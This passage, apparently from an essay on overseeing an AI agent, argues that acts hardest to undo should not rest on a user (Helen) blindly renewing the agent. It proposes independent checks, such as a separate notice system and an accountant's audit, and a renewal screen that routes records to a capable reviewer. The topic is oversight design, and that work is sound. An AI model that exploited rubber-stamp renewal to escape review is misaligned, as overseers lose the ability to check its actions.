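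So the acts that are hardest to undo shouldn't depend on renewal. A separate system for formal notices protects the tenant in month 9 even if Helen has renewed blindly, and the accountant can find the overpayment even if she doesn't read his sample. The renewal screen could also let her say that she can't follow the work, keep the agent anyway and have its records sent to someone who can. That would give her less reason to pretend she has read the report.
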